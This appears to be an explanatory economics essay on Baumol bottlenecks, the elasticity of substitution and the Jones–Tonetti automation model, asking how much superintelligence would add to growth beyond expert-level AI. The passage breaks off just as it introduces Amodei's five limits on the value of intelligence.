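# Baumol bottlenecks and the value of intelligence beyond the human level

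## The question and the economics behind it

As some activities in an economy become more productive, spending and labour shift towards those that do not, and overall growth slows. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease, after the American economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s with theatres and orchestras in mind. The same reasoning is now used in a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Laboratory experiments, power stations and human habits change slowly. An essential input that changes slowly becomes a bottleneck, or weak link, which limits total output however much the other inputs improve.

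Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much more superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would achieve than AI that works as well as human experts. Some expect little more, because the bottlenecks would limit superintelligence almost as much as expert-level AI. Others expect a great deal more. Some of them argue that full automation, with machines doing the physical work as well as the thinking, would leave no slow human sector. Others argue that superintelligence would find ways around obstacles that stop human experts. The answer also matters for policy, because governments that agreed to halt AI development at the expert level would give up very little if the sceptics are right, but perhaps most of the benefits if they are wrong.

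### The expert level and the step beyond it

Expert-level AI matches good human experts across tasks without exceeding the best of them. Anyone with enough computers can copy it and run it fast, and a million tireless copies of a competent chemist would still count as expert-level AI. So a good part of what people credit to superintelligence, the volume and speed of the work, comes with the step from present AI to the expert level. The further step to superintelligence adds only the benefits of better thinking, which are ideas that any number of competent experts would have reached much later or never. How much this adds depends on the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more one achieves when intelligence increases and the other inputs stay the same.

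AI systems do not improve evenly across fields. Chess programs have outplayed every human champion for some two decades and can do nothing else, and a more general system can also be superhuman in one field and weak in another. The steps to human level and beyond it therefore overlap in time. Superhuman mathematics may arrive years before expert-level plumbing, and an economy that needs both will be held back by a shortage of plumbers. Similarly, if a job takes ten skills and an AI has nine of them at a superhuman level, the tenth limits how fast the work gets done.

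### Baumol's argument

Baumol and his Princeton colleague William Bowen wanted to know why performing arts organisations were always short of money. In a 1965 article, quoted in Naked Keynesianism's *Baumol's cost disease and healthcare* (2013), they observed that a violinist's hourly output in a Schubert quartet is "relatively fixed". According to New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, their book *Performing Arts* (1966) calculated that a live performance of a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes about three man-hours, and nobody has found a way to do it with fewer. By contrast, the book estimated that output per man-hour across the whole economy had risen by roughly 2 per cent a year over the preceding half-century.

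Wages connect the two facts. A factory whose workers produce 2 per cent more each year can pay them 2 per cent more without raising prices. An orchestra has to offer similar raises or eventually lose its players, but they produce no more than before. Even in a well-run orchestra, the cost of a concert therefore rises by 2 per cent a year relative to the factory's goods, doubling in 35 years.

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the observation into a model of a whole economy. He sorted activities by the role labour plays in them. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of labour went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In teaching, the labour is nearly the product itself, and parents object when classes grow to fifty. The model has one sector of each kind. Output per worker stays constant in the slow sector and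 grows at a rate *r* in the fast one, and wages in both sectors grow at *r*. The cost per unit of output therefore rises without limit in the slow sector and stays constant in the fast one.

The effect on growth depends on how buyers respond as slow goods become more expensive. Some of these goods lose their customers. Baumol's examples include hand-worked furniture and large private houses, which even the wealthy no longer wanted to run. But people went on paying for education and retailing. If buyers keep the two kinds of output in a fixed proportion, workers have to move steadily into the slow sector, and the growth rate of the whole economy becomes *r*/(1 + *K*e^(*rt*)), where *t* is time and *K* is the ratio of slow to fast output, adjusted for their starting productivities. This equals *r* multiplied by the share of workers still in the fast sector, so growth falls as that share shrinks.

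A numerical example shows how quickly this happens. In an essay that warns against careless use of the cost disease, Coey (2025) imagines an economy that makes only houses and computer code, where people want exactly one unit of code with every house. It has 100 workers, each of whom can at first produce either one house or one unit of code a year. Coding productivity then doubles repeatedly, while house-building productivity stays the same.

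| Doublings of coding productivity | Workers writing code | Houses built, and units of code written, per year | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 1 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 88.9 | 11% |
| 4 | 5.9 | 94.1 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 97.0 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.1% |

If each doubling takes ten years, the economy starts out growing at about 3.5 per cent a year. Growth falls to 0.8 per cent after thirty years and 0.2 per cent after fifty, although the coders keep improving at the same rate. Growth falls towards the slow sector's rate of improvement, which here is zero. If the builders improved by 1 per cent a year, growth would fall towards 1 per cent instead.

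Now suppose that expert-level AI supplied the first three doublings and superintelligence supplied an endless series of further ones. The first three raise output from 50 to 88.9, a gain of 78 per cent. All the later doublings together add at most another 12.5 per cent. This simplified version of the sceptics' case assumes that superintelligence does not help build houses and that no amount of code can make up for a missing house.

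### Complements and substitutes

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how well one good can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two goods they buy when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. Cars and tyres are complements, with a σ near zero. If the price of tyres halves, drivers still want four per car, so total spending on tyres falls. Coach and train tickets between the same two cities are substitutes, with a σ above 1. If coach tickets become cheaper, enough passengers may switch from the train to increase the coach company's share of total spending on the journey.

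The value 1 is the dividing line because spending shifts in opposite directions on either side of it. Overall growth is an average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending. Below 1, the sector that gets cheaper takes a shrinking share of spending and so contributes less and less to overall growth, which is Baumol's result. Above 1, its share expands and overall growth climbs towards the fast sector's rate. At exactly 1, the shares stay constant, so in the economy of houses and code every doubling would add the same 41 per cent.

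A σ below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but this doesn't settle the matter in the sceptics' favour, because the height of the ceiling varies enormously with σ. In an economy that starts with half its spending in each sector and keeps a constant σ below 1, endless progress in one sector multiplies total output by 2^(1/(1−σ)). With a σ of zero, as in the table, output can only double. With a σ of 0.5 it can quadruple, with 0.8 it can grow 32-fold, and with 0.9 about a thousandfold. Economists who agree that tasks are complements can therefore still disagree greatly about how much intelligence is worth.

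σ can also change. Baumol called the difference between his two kinds of activity "a matter of degree rather than an absolute dichotomy", and he noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. A Schubert performance that takes three man-hours can be recorded and serve millions of listeners. Coey adds that the more expensive the slow sector's output becomes, the more an inventor can earn by finding a replacement for it. But a listener who wants live players in the room will not accept a recording, however good, and learning how common such preferences are requires studying people rather than improving technology.

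### Level, growth rate and waiting time

A bottleneck may limit the level of output, its growth rate or how quickly a discovery can be made, and people often switch between these when they argue about AI. In the table, the level is capped, and output never rises above 100 houses and 100 units of code. A falling growth rate does not by itself imply such a cap. If an economy adds the same amount of output every year, its percentage growth rate keeps falling, but its output eventually passes any given level.

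Measured growth can also be slow when people are very rich. When code becomes almost free, statisticians give it almost no weight, so further progress in code adds little to measured growth. Coey compares this with artificial light, which improved people's lives enormously, though most of the benefit does not appear in gross domestic product (GDP). He warns that stagnation amid such abundance would look nothing like a present-day economy on the edge of recession. He is right about growth rates, but slow growth does not always come with great wealth, since with a σ of zero the people in the table never become more than twice as rich.

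Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend thinking about levels first. To become twice as rich in fifteen years, a country needs to grow by only 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make it ten times as rich over the same period and a hundred times as rich after thirty years. Moll and Imas consider rates above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They say expressly that they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100, so someone could accept their whole claim and still believe that superintelligence will eventually make people a thousand times richer.

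Waiting time is separate from labour time. A string quartet playing for 45 minutes uses three hours of labour. Robot musicians would reduce the human labour to zero, but the piece would still last 45 minutes. This is serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another, and running more of them in parallel does not shorten it. A drug trial that follows its patients for five years takes five years whether one statistician is waiting for the data or a million are. But researchers can run many trials at once, so a long wait for each discovery may delay the benefits of better AI without making them smaller in the end.

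### How far apart the forecasts are

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists fourteen predictions of how much AI will add to annual growth. They were published between March 2023 and September 2025 and range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest is from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Budget modellers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School estimated 0.15 points, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated 1.5. At the other end, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached 18 per cent in a scenario of full automation within twenty years. A model from the research group Epoch AI produced 30 per cent under its default settings, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, said that he did not personally expect that for the United States within ten years. After a decade, an economy growing by 2 per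 cent a year is 22 per cent larger, while one growing by 30 per cent a year is almost fourteen times its original size.

Much of that range comes from forecasters' different assumptions about what AI can do. Acemoglu assumed that AI could do 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With average savings of 27 per cent on labour costs in those tasks, total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, rises by no more than 0.71 per cent over the decade. Goldman Sachs assumed an AI that could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and excluded robots. Neither estimate covers AI that performs every task at expert level, let alone better. In 2023, Korinek, Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson described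 an AI that makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive, which works out at 2.8 points of extra growth in Cunningham's table. A year later, Korinek and Suh assumed machines that can do everything, and growth rose roughly tenfold. Even the highest figures in the table come from machines replacing people in every task, so the table shows how far forecasters disagree about reaching the human level but contains almost nothing on the value of passing it.

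Different premises explain only part of the gap. Few prominent economists now deny that AI may become very capable. In July 2026 more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a statement organised by Brynjolfsson and other economists (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute summarised its first proposition as the claim that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. Moll and Imas think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, yet they still expect single-digit growth.

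In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress. Assuming this scenario, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts surveyed forecast American growth of only around 4 per cent a year. Their median forecast without that assumption was 2.5 per cent, and employees of AI companies gave the same median as academic economists. The disagreement between AI insiders and economists may therefore be sharper among those who publish forecasts than among people who work in the two fields.

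Debate has hardly moved the two camps where they differ. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a self-described sceptic, describes a forecasting tournament that the same institute ran in 2022 with 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Participants estimated, among other things, the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100. The median expert said 25 per cent and the median superforecaster 5 per cent. The organisers then had participants read one another's arguments and rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards the experts' median was still 25 per cent, but the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 per cent, so a fivefold difference had become tenfold. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposed views each spent between 20 and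 80 hours learning to state the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

The *Asterisk* essay concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, and that people fall back on beliefs formed from a lifetime of evidence unrelated to AI. As an example of a weak argument, it cites a growth model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which growth either explodes or continues as usual, depending on the assumptions. That is a fair criticism of models as a means of persuasion. The tournament is weaker evidence for the essay's conclusion, because its question combined whether very capable AI will arrive by 2100 with what such AI would do to the economy. An answer of 5 per cent could reflect doubt about either.

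Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement more specifically to weak links in production, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth and AI researchers largely do not. He uses the same model by Jones and Tonetti as his example. The two explanations are compatible, since the conviction that some essential task will always lag behind is the sort of belief economists draw from two centuries of industrial history.

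## The case that the slowest tasks hold back growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electric light, cars, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) illustrates why in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People now have about 100 million times more transistors in their desktop computers than they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a researcher still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

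Jones finds both a sharp acceleration in growth and "business as usual" plausible and expects something in between, according to *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of the article. New ideas get harder to find, so growth might have slowed without each new technology, and AI may only keep growth at 2 per cent for a few more decades. But in slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones says he believes that AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He argues that growth will accelerate strongly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which will take decades. Jones took leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic.

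### Automation with a slow remainder

The argument took its present form in a 2019 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In it, Aghion, Jones and Jones described AI as the latest stage of a process that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine, and combined this view with Baumol's cost disease. An older model by Joseph Zeira had in effect set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 1. In that model, growth speeds up and the owners of machines receive a rising share of national income whenever firms automate more tasks, but neither happened for most of the twentieth century.

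With σ below 1, automation can continue indefinitely without either effect. When machines take over a task, capital's share of income rises. But machine-made goods also get cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, which lowers capital's share. Aghion and colleagues show that these two forces can balance if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. In their example, output grows steadily and capital's share levels off at about one third. People do a shrinking share of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. Even when machines do nearly everything else, growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

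### The value of unlimited cognitive work

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since quantified the idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, so every task is essential.

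Suppose that AI takes over one group of tasks. Let *X* be the output of that group, *R* the output of all other tasks, and *k* the number (1−σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1. Total output *Y* then satisfies

*Y*^(−*k*) = *aX*^(−*k*) + *bR*^(−*k*)

where *a* and *b* are weights. In a competitive economy, the first term on the right makes up the same fraction of the total as the first group's share of spending, *s*. Now let *X* grow without limit while *R* stays the same. Because the exponent is negative, the first term shrinks to zero and the right-hand side falls to 1−*s* of its former value. Solving for *Y* shows that output has risen by a factor of

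(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If software became infinitely productive at every task it now does, GDP would rise by 2 per cent at a σ of 0.5 and by 0.9 per cent at their preferred value of 0.3.

Their bolder example covers all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so *s* is one third. At a σ of 0.3, making cognitive work infinitely productive raises GDP by 19 per cent (the paper rounds it down to 18). That is about nine years of growth at the usual 2 per cent.

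The same equation gives the gain from a limited improvement. If cognitive output rises by a factor *m* and everything else stays the same, GDP rises by a factor of ((1−*s*) + *s*·*m*^(−*k*))^(−1/*k*). The table shows the results for *s* = 1/3.

| σ | Cognitive output × 2 | × 10 | × 100 | Unlimited | Further gain from × 10 to unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% | under 0.01% |
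| 0.3 | 14% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 43% | 49% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 73% | 120% | 158% | 49% |

Copies of expert-level AI might well multiply cognitive output tenfold without any superhuman ability. If superintelligence then made cognitive output unlimited, it would add a further 0.1% to GDP if σ is 0.3, and almost 50% if σ is 0.7. The gain from the first tenfold increase is only about four times as large at the higher value of σ, while the gain from going on to unlimited output is several hundred times as large. Uncertainty about σ therefore matters much more for the value of passing the human level than for the value of reaching it.

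The formula holds the rest of the economy constant, so it leaves out what displaced workers do next. In the example of houses and code, the coders became builders, which is why the exponent there was 1/(1−σ) rather than σ/(1−σ). If all the displaced cognitive workers took up physical work and did it as well as the people already there, labour in the physical tasks would double, and at a σ of 0.3 GDP would rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19. Expert-level AI would then be worth much more than the formula suggests. The value of going beyond expert level would hardly change, since raising cognitive output from tenfold to unlimited would still add less than 0.2 per cent.

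Large gains require AI to do almost everything. If σ is 0.3, AI would have to do tasks that make up 80 per cent of the economy infinitely well to double GDP, and 99.5 per cent to multiply it by ten. Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks made up 5 per cent of the economy, unlimited output of everything else would multiply GDP by 3.6. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks.

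Superhuman ability in one field could do great damage even if slower tasks elsewhere mean that it adds almost nothing to output. Jones points out that when every link in production is essential, damage to a single one can do great harm, and that someone could use an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### The record since 1950

These calculations all assume that greater intelligence only produces more cognitive work. If it also leads to machines that can do a task people do now, such as the rewiring, that task moves from *R* to *X* and the ceiling rises. Jones and Tonetti's study of past growth suggests that most of the gains came from machines taking over tasks from people.

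They took official American data on output, labour and capital for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, and similar series, some of them shorter, for agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. No official series records which tasks machines have taken over, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. For each sector, it listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that firms needed in 1950 as well as today, then estimated how far firms had automated each task, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

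Switching from a worker to a machine does not immediately raise productivity, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti suggest that today's graduates would probably not be much better than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

In their calculation, when machines take over some tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on the rest. With a σ of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year has the same effect as making workers 1.7/(1−0.3), or about 2.4 per cent, more productive each year. The official data imply that this labour-augmenting productivity rose by 2.3 per cent a year, which leaves about −0.1 per cent for everything else, including any improvement in workers' abilities. To account for total productivity growth of 1.2 per cent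 a year, machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines already in use went on improving at their actual pace. Private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. The tasks done by machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income, which was actually 42 per cent in 2023, would have fallen to almost zero. If AI follows the same pattern, improving it from expert to superhuman performance on tasks it already does will add little to growth compared with extending it to new tasks.

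The exact figure depends heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti publish these checks:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | ChatGPT's automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' minimum lead over people, private business (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Minimum loss of productivity growth: private business | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |
| Motor vehicles | 48% | 57% | 74% | not given |
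| Retail | 37% | 50% | 73% | not given |
| Software | 25% | 50% | 95% | not given |
| Agriculture | 22% | 28% | 39% | not given |
| Computers | 14% | 20% | 30% | not given |

A loss of 134 per cent would mean that productivity had fallen for seventy years while machines kept improving, which is hard to believe. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, machines' minimum lead over people in private business almost disappears, and so does the support for the main result. In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. In that draft they put machines' lead at 5 points or more and concluded that a freeze in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. New machine tasks clearly mattered, as comparing a combine harvester with hand threshing shows. But the estimate of how much they mattered depends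 on a language model's estimates of what firms had automated in 1957 or 1967, which nobody has yet checked against an independent count.

The computer industry also fits the pattern less well. Its productivity grew by 12.8 per cent a year from 1987 to 2017, and a freeze in 1987 would have removed at least 20 per cent of that growth. This minimum is small partly because the period is shorter, and the true loss could be much higher. Still, these figures are consistent with most of the industry's progress having come from doing the same tasks better.

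### Simulating the next century

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Higher output pays for more research, which produces ideas that improve machines until they are cheap enough to take over more tasks, and this raises output again. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the slower version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

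At the slower speed, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. At the faster speed, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May 2026 slides, Jones calls the faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. His updated growth rates for this case are 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040, when income would be about three times its old trend.

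The equations give infinite income only because they contain no other limit. AI will not create more land or natural resources, for example, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's article by the managing editor of the journal that published it.

Growth in the very long run depends on the last few tasks, and Jones and Tonetti consider three cases. If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the third case, some labour is always necessary, but the share of tasks that need it shrinks towards zero. Growth in that case, at the slower speed, creeps up towards 19 per cent a year over a very long time. For the next 75 years, however, income at the slower speed follows almost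 the same path in all three cases, so whether robots replace electricians in 2110 or never should make little difference to a forecast for 2060.

Jones and Tonetti present these results as evidence that weak links slow the acceleration, and they are right that even the explosion takes decades. But with the same σ, their model can produce either an economy in 2060 much like today's or one without historical precedent, depending on how fast machines improve as ideas accumulate. They do not separate expert-level AI from superintelligence, which would enter their model through this rate. If minds far better than ours designed machines, including robots, the computer industry's pace might be a reasonable or even cautious guide for the whole economy. The small gains in the table of cognitive output are consistent with a possible explosion before 2060 because the table holds physical tasks constant,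 while in the simulation machines gradually take them over.

### The evidence for a low σ

No one has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and found an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that machines already do and also automate more tasks. The published figures include both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits for σ and settle on 0.3.

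The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but with σ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the gain from unlimited cognitive work could be anywhere from 19 to 158 per cent. The estimates of σ also come from ordinary changes in wages and machine prices. Applying them to a world where cognitive work costs nothing assumes that σ stays the same through a change far larger than any in the data.

A second piece of evidence is the share of national income that goes to computers. It rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. A falling share would be expected if σ is below 1. But with a σ of 0.3 and no new uses for computers, even a tenfold drop in the price of computing since 2000 would have cut the share from 4.3 per cent to about 0.9. Either new uses made up most of the difference or σ is well above 0.3, and the income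 share alone is not enough to tell which.

Jones's own figures have also varied. Conversable Economist reports from his article that AI able to replace half of all economic inputs, by doing all cognitive labour, would raise GDP by 19 per cent. That matches the formula with a σ of 0.2. A σ of 0.3 would give 35 per cent, and with the 0.5 that Jones uses elsewhere in the article to keep the algebra simple, GDP would double. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, Bayesian Investor's critical reply from July 2026, also gives the paper's σ as 0.2. Such differences are normal in unfinished research, and Jones calls his calculations illustrative, but they make 19 per cent unreliable as an estimate of what unlimited intelligence is worth.

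A single σ also combines different kinds of substitution. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a response to another estimate of AI's effect on growth, models the economy as industries such as accounting and bricklaying, each using both kinds of input. A bricklaying firm can change its mix of inputs, and customers can buy more accounting and less bricklaying. AI may make the first kind of substitution much easier without affecting the second. Past data on the whole economy mix the two, so they are little help in predicting how σ would change.

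This uncertainty may explain much of the wider dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists and other experts and found that their disagreement about growth came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

### Coey's objections

The economist Dominic Coey calls Jones and Tonetti's measurement of past automation very reasonable, but he doubts it will change the mind of anyone who expects AI to transform the economy. He writes that the model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, and he suggests several ways AI might invalidate the model.

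In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks instead, since those are the most profitable to solve. But inventors have had good reason to automate expensive work since the Industrial Revolution, and the pattern that Jones and Tonetti fit to the years since 1950 already reflects their efforts. The objection succeeds only if AI makes a chosen problem easier to solve, not just more profitable. A superintelligence might do that, and so might copies of an expert-level AI if more effort is enough to solve the bottleneck.

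Coey's second suggestion is to count AI systems as workers. In the model, human labour grows and improves slowly, and this is the main drag on growth. The number of digital workers would grow as fast as companies invested in them. He thinks AI is already becoming something like this in software engineering. But Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people completely within each task, so a digital worker in an office job has the same effect as any other machine that takes over a task. The main drag would disappear only if digital workers could also do the physical tasks, which would require bodies.

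Bayesian Investor's reply centres on this. He expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. He argues that the value of σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, although energy and other physical inputs may still limit growth. He thinks that the remaining obstacles in robotics are mostly ordinary hardware engineering, and that the data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the change. He is right about the dates, but his main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and most of those tasks are done on computers. He claims that physical tasks will follow, which Jones and Tonetti doubt. Checking each side's predictions for an electrician's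 job in 2035 against what happens would test their views better than any data on past growth.

Coey also suggests that AI could make people better at the bottleneck tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that each task is done either by people or by machines, but an electrician may work with an AI that reads the building's plans, finds the fault and checks the result. With this kind of help, an economy could keep growing at a decent rate even if it never automated its last 3 per cent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti set human improvement at 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they say they chose by introspection. If AI assistance raised that to 3 per cent permanently, long-run growth in their pessimistic case would also be 3 per cent. Superintelligence might give the electrician better advice than an expert would, but the electrician would still have to do the physical work, such as pulling cables through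 the wall.

Coey also questions whether research will keep working as it has. In the model, the number of new ideas each year is proportional to *R*^*λ* × *Q*^*φ*, where *R* now stands for research spending and *Q* for the stock of existing ideas. Jones and Tonetti set *λ* to 1 and *φ* to −2, and the negative *φ* means each discovery makes the next one harder. Coey thinks AI could raise both exponents, because it helps scientists combine earlier results and choose which hypotheses to pursue. He adds that the model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular.

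A small change in *φ* could alter long-run growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise the loop from ideas to output and back in a single number. If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero, growth eventually settles down when this number is below 1 and explodes when it is above 1. At the slower speed the number is 0.95. Raising *φ* from −2 to −1.8 would push it past 1, and raising *φ* to −1 would bring it to about 1.4. In the January draft, the number was above 1 before any increase in *φ*.

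The next few decades would change much less. A rough formula in the paper's appendix gives the time until the explosion as 1/((*F*−1)*g*) years, where *F* is the strength of the loop and *g* is the initial growth rate. With a strength of 1.4 and initial growth of 2 per cent, the wait is 125 years. The formula probably underestimates the wait. At the computer industry's pace, it gives 23 years, while the full simulation takes about 40. Better research methods alone would therefore not bring rapid growth soon. AI would also have to speed up the improvement of machines across the economy, including those that do physical work.

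Finally, Coey argues in his earlier essay that people can become much better off while measured growth falls towards zero. If statisticians valued all output at today's prices, the growing output of code in his example would keep measured growth well above zero. One could reply that small annual growth rates still add up to a correct picture of living standards over time. Coey answers that this is true only if people divide their spending in the same way however rich they become, and that statistics also miss many quality improvements and new goods.

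This objection does little to weaken the 19 per cent figure, which follows directly from the assumption that cognitive work is a poor substitute for everything else, not from adding up official growth rates. If people's wants really have that structure, they gain at most 19 per cent from unlimited cognitive work. The objection is stronger for benefits that GDP leaves out altogether. Conversable Economist gives the example of medical research. If AI helped researchers add decades of healthy life, people might value that far more than any increase in output, and little of it would appear in the growth figures.

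## The case that intelligence has diminishing returns

Jones and Tonetti ask what an economy gains when the quantity of cognitive work becomes unlimited. A related argument concerns the quality of that work. Once AI is very capable, slow experiments, missing data and human institutions may hold it back so much that an even more intelligent system would achieve little more. The best-known version of this argument is in Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who heads Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in high expectations, predicted that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. But he also wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and much of the essay is about the obstacles it faces.

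### A country of geniuses

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do with a computer and an internet connection, and do it better than the most capable people in the world. It can work on a task for weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell human assistants what to do. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working roughly ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

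This is well above expert-level AI, which does not exceed the best humans. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* notes that others might call such a system artificial superintelligence. Even if Amodei is right that intelligence beyond this point adds little, going from a competent chemist to a country of Nobel laureates could still be very valuable.

He thinks it is. By his estimate, biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or a new kind of microscopy, and these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in the field. He believes the rate could be at least ten times higher with many more talented, creative researchers. A tiny number of scientists, often the same ones repeatedly, make most of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists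 had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

These are good reasons to think that exceptional ability matters in biology. But Amodei imagines more researchers and better ones at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold speed-up would come from ability and how much from numbers. A million copies of an ordinary biologist might also have noticed the use for CRISPR sooner, because more biologists would have been looking.

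Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that AI will improve itself and solve every scientific and practical problem within seconds or days. The other, which he finds equally implausible, is that data and social factors already limit progress so strongly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He writes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised this second possibility as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully believe it. Sceptics who quote Amodei's list of limits to support stopping at the expert level are therefore using it for a conclusion he rejects.

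### Five limits

An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking what similarly limits the benefit of adding more intelligence when it is already plentiful, and he proposes five answers.

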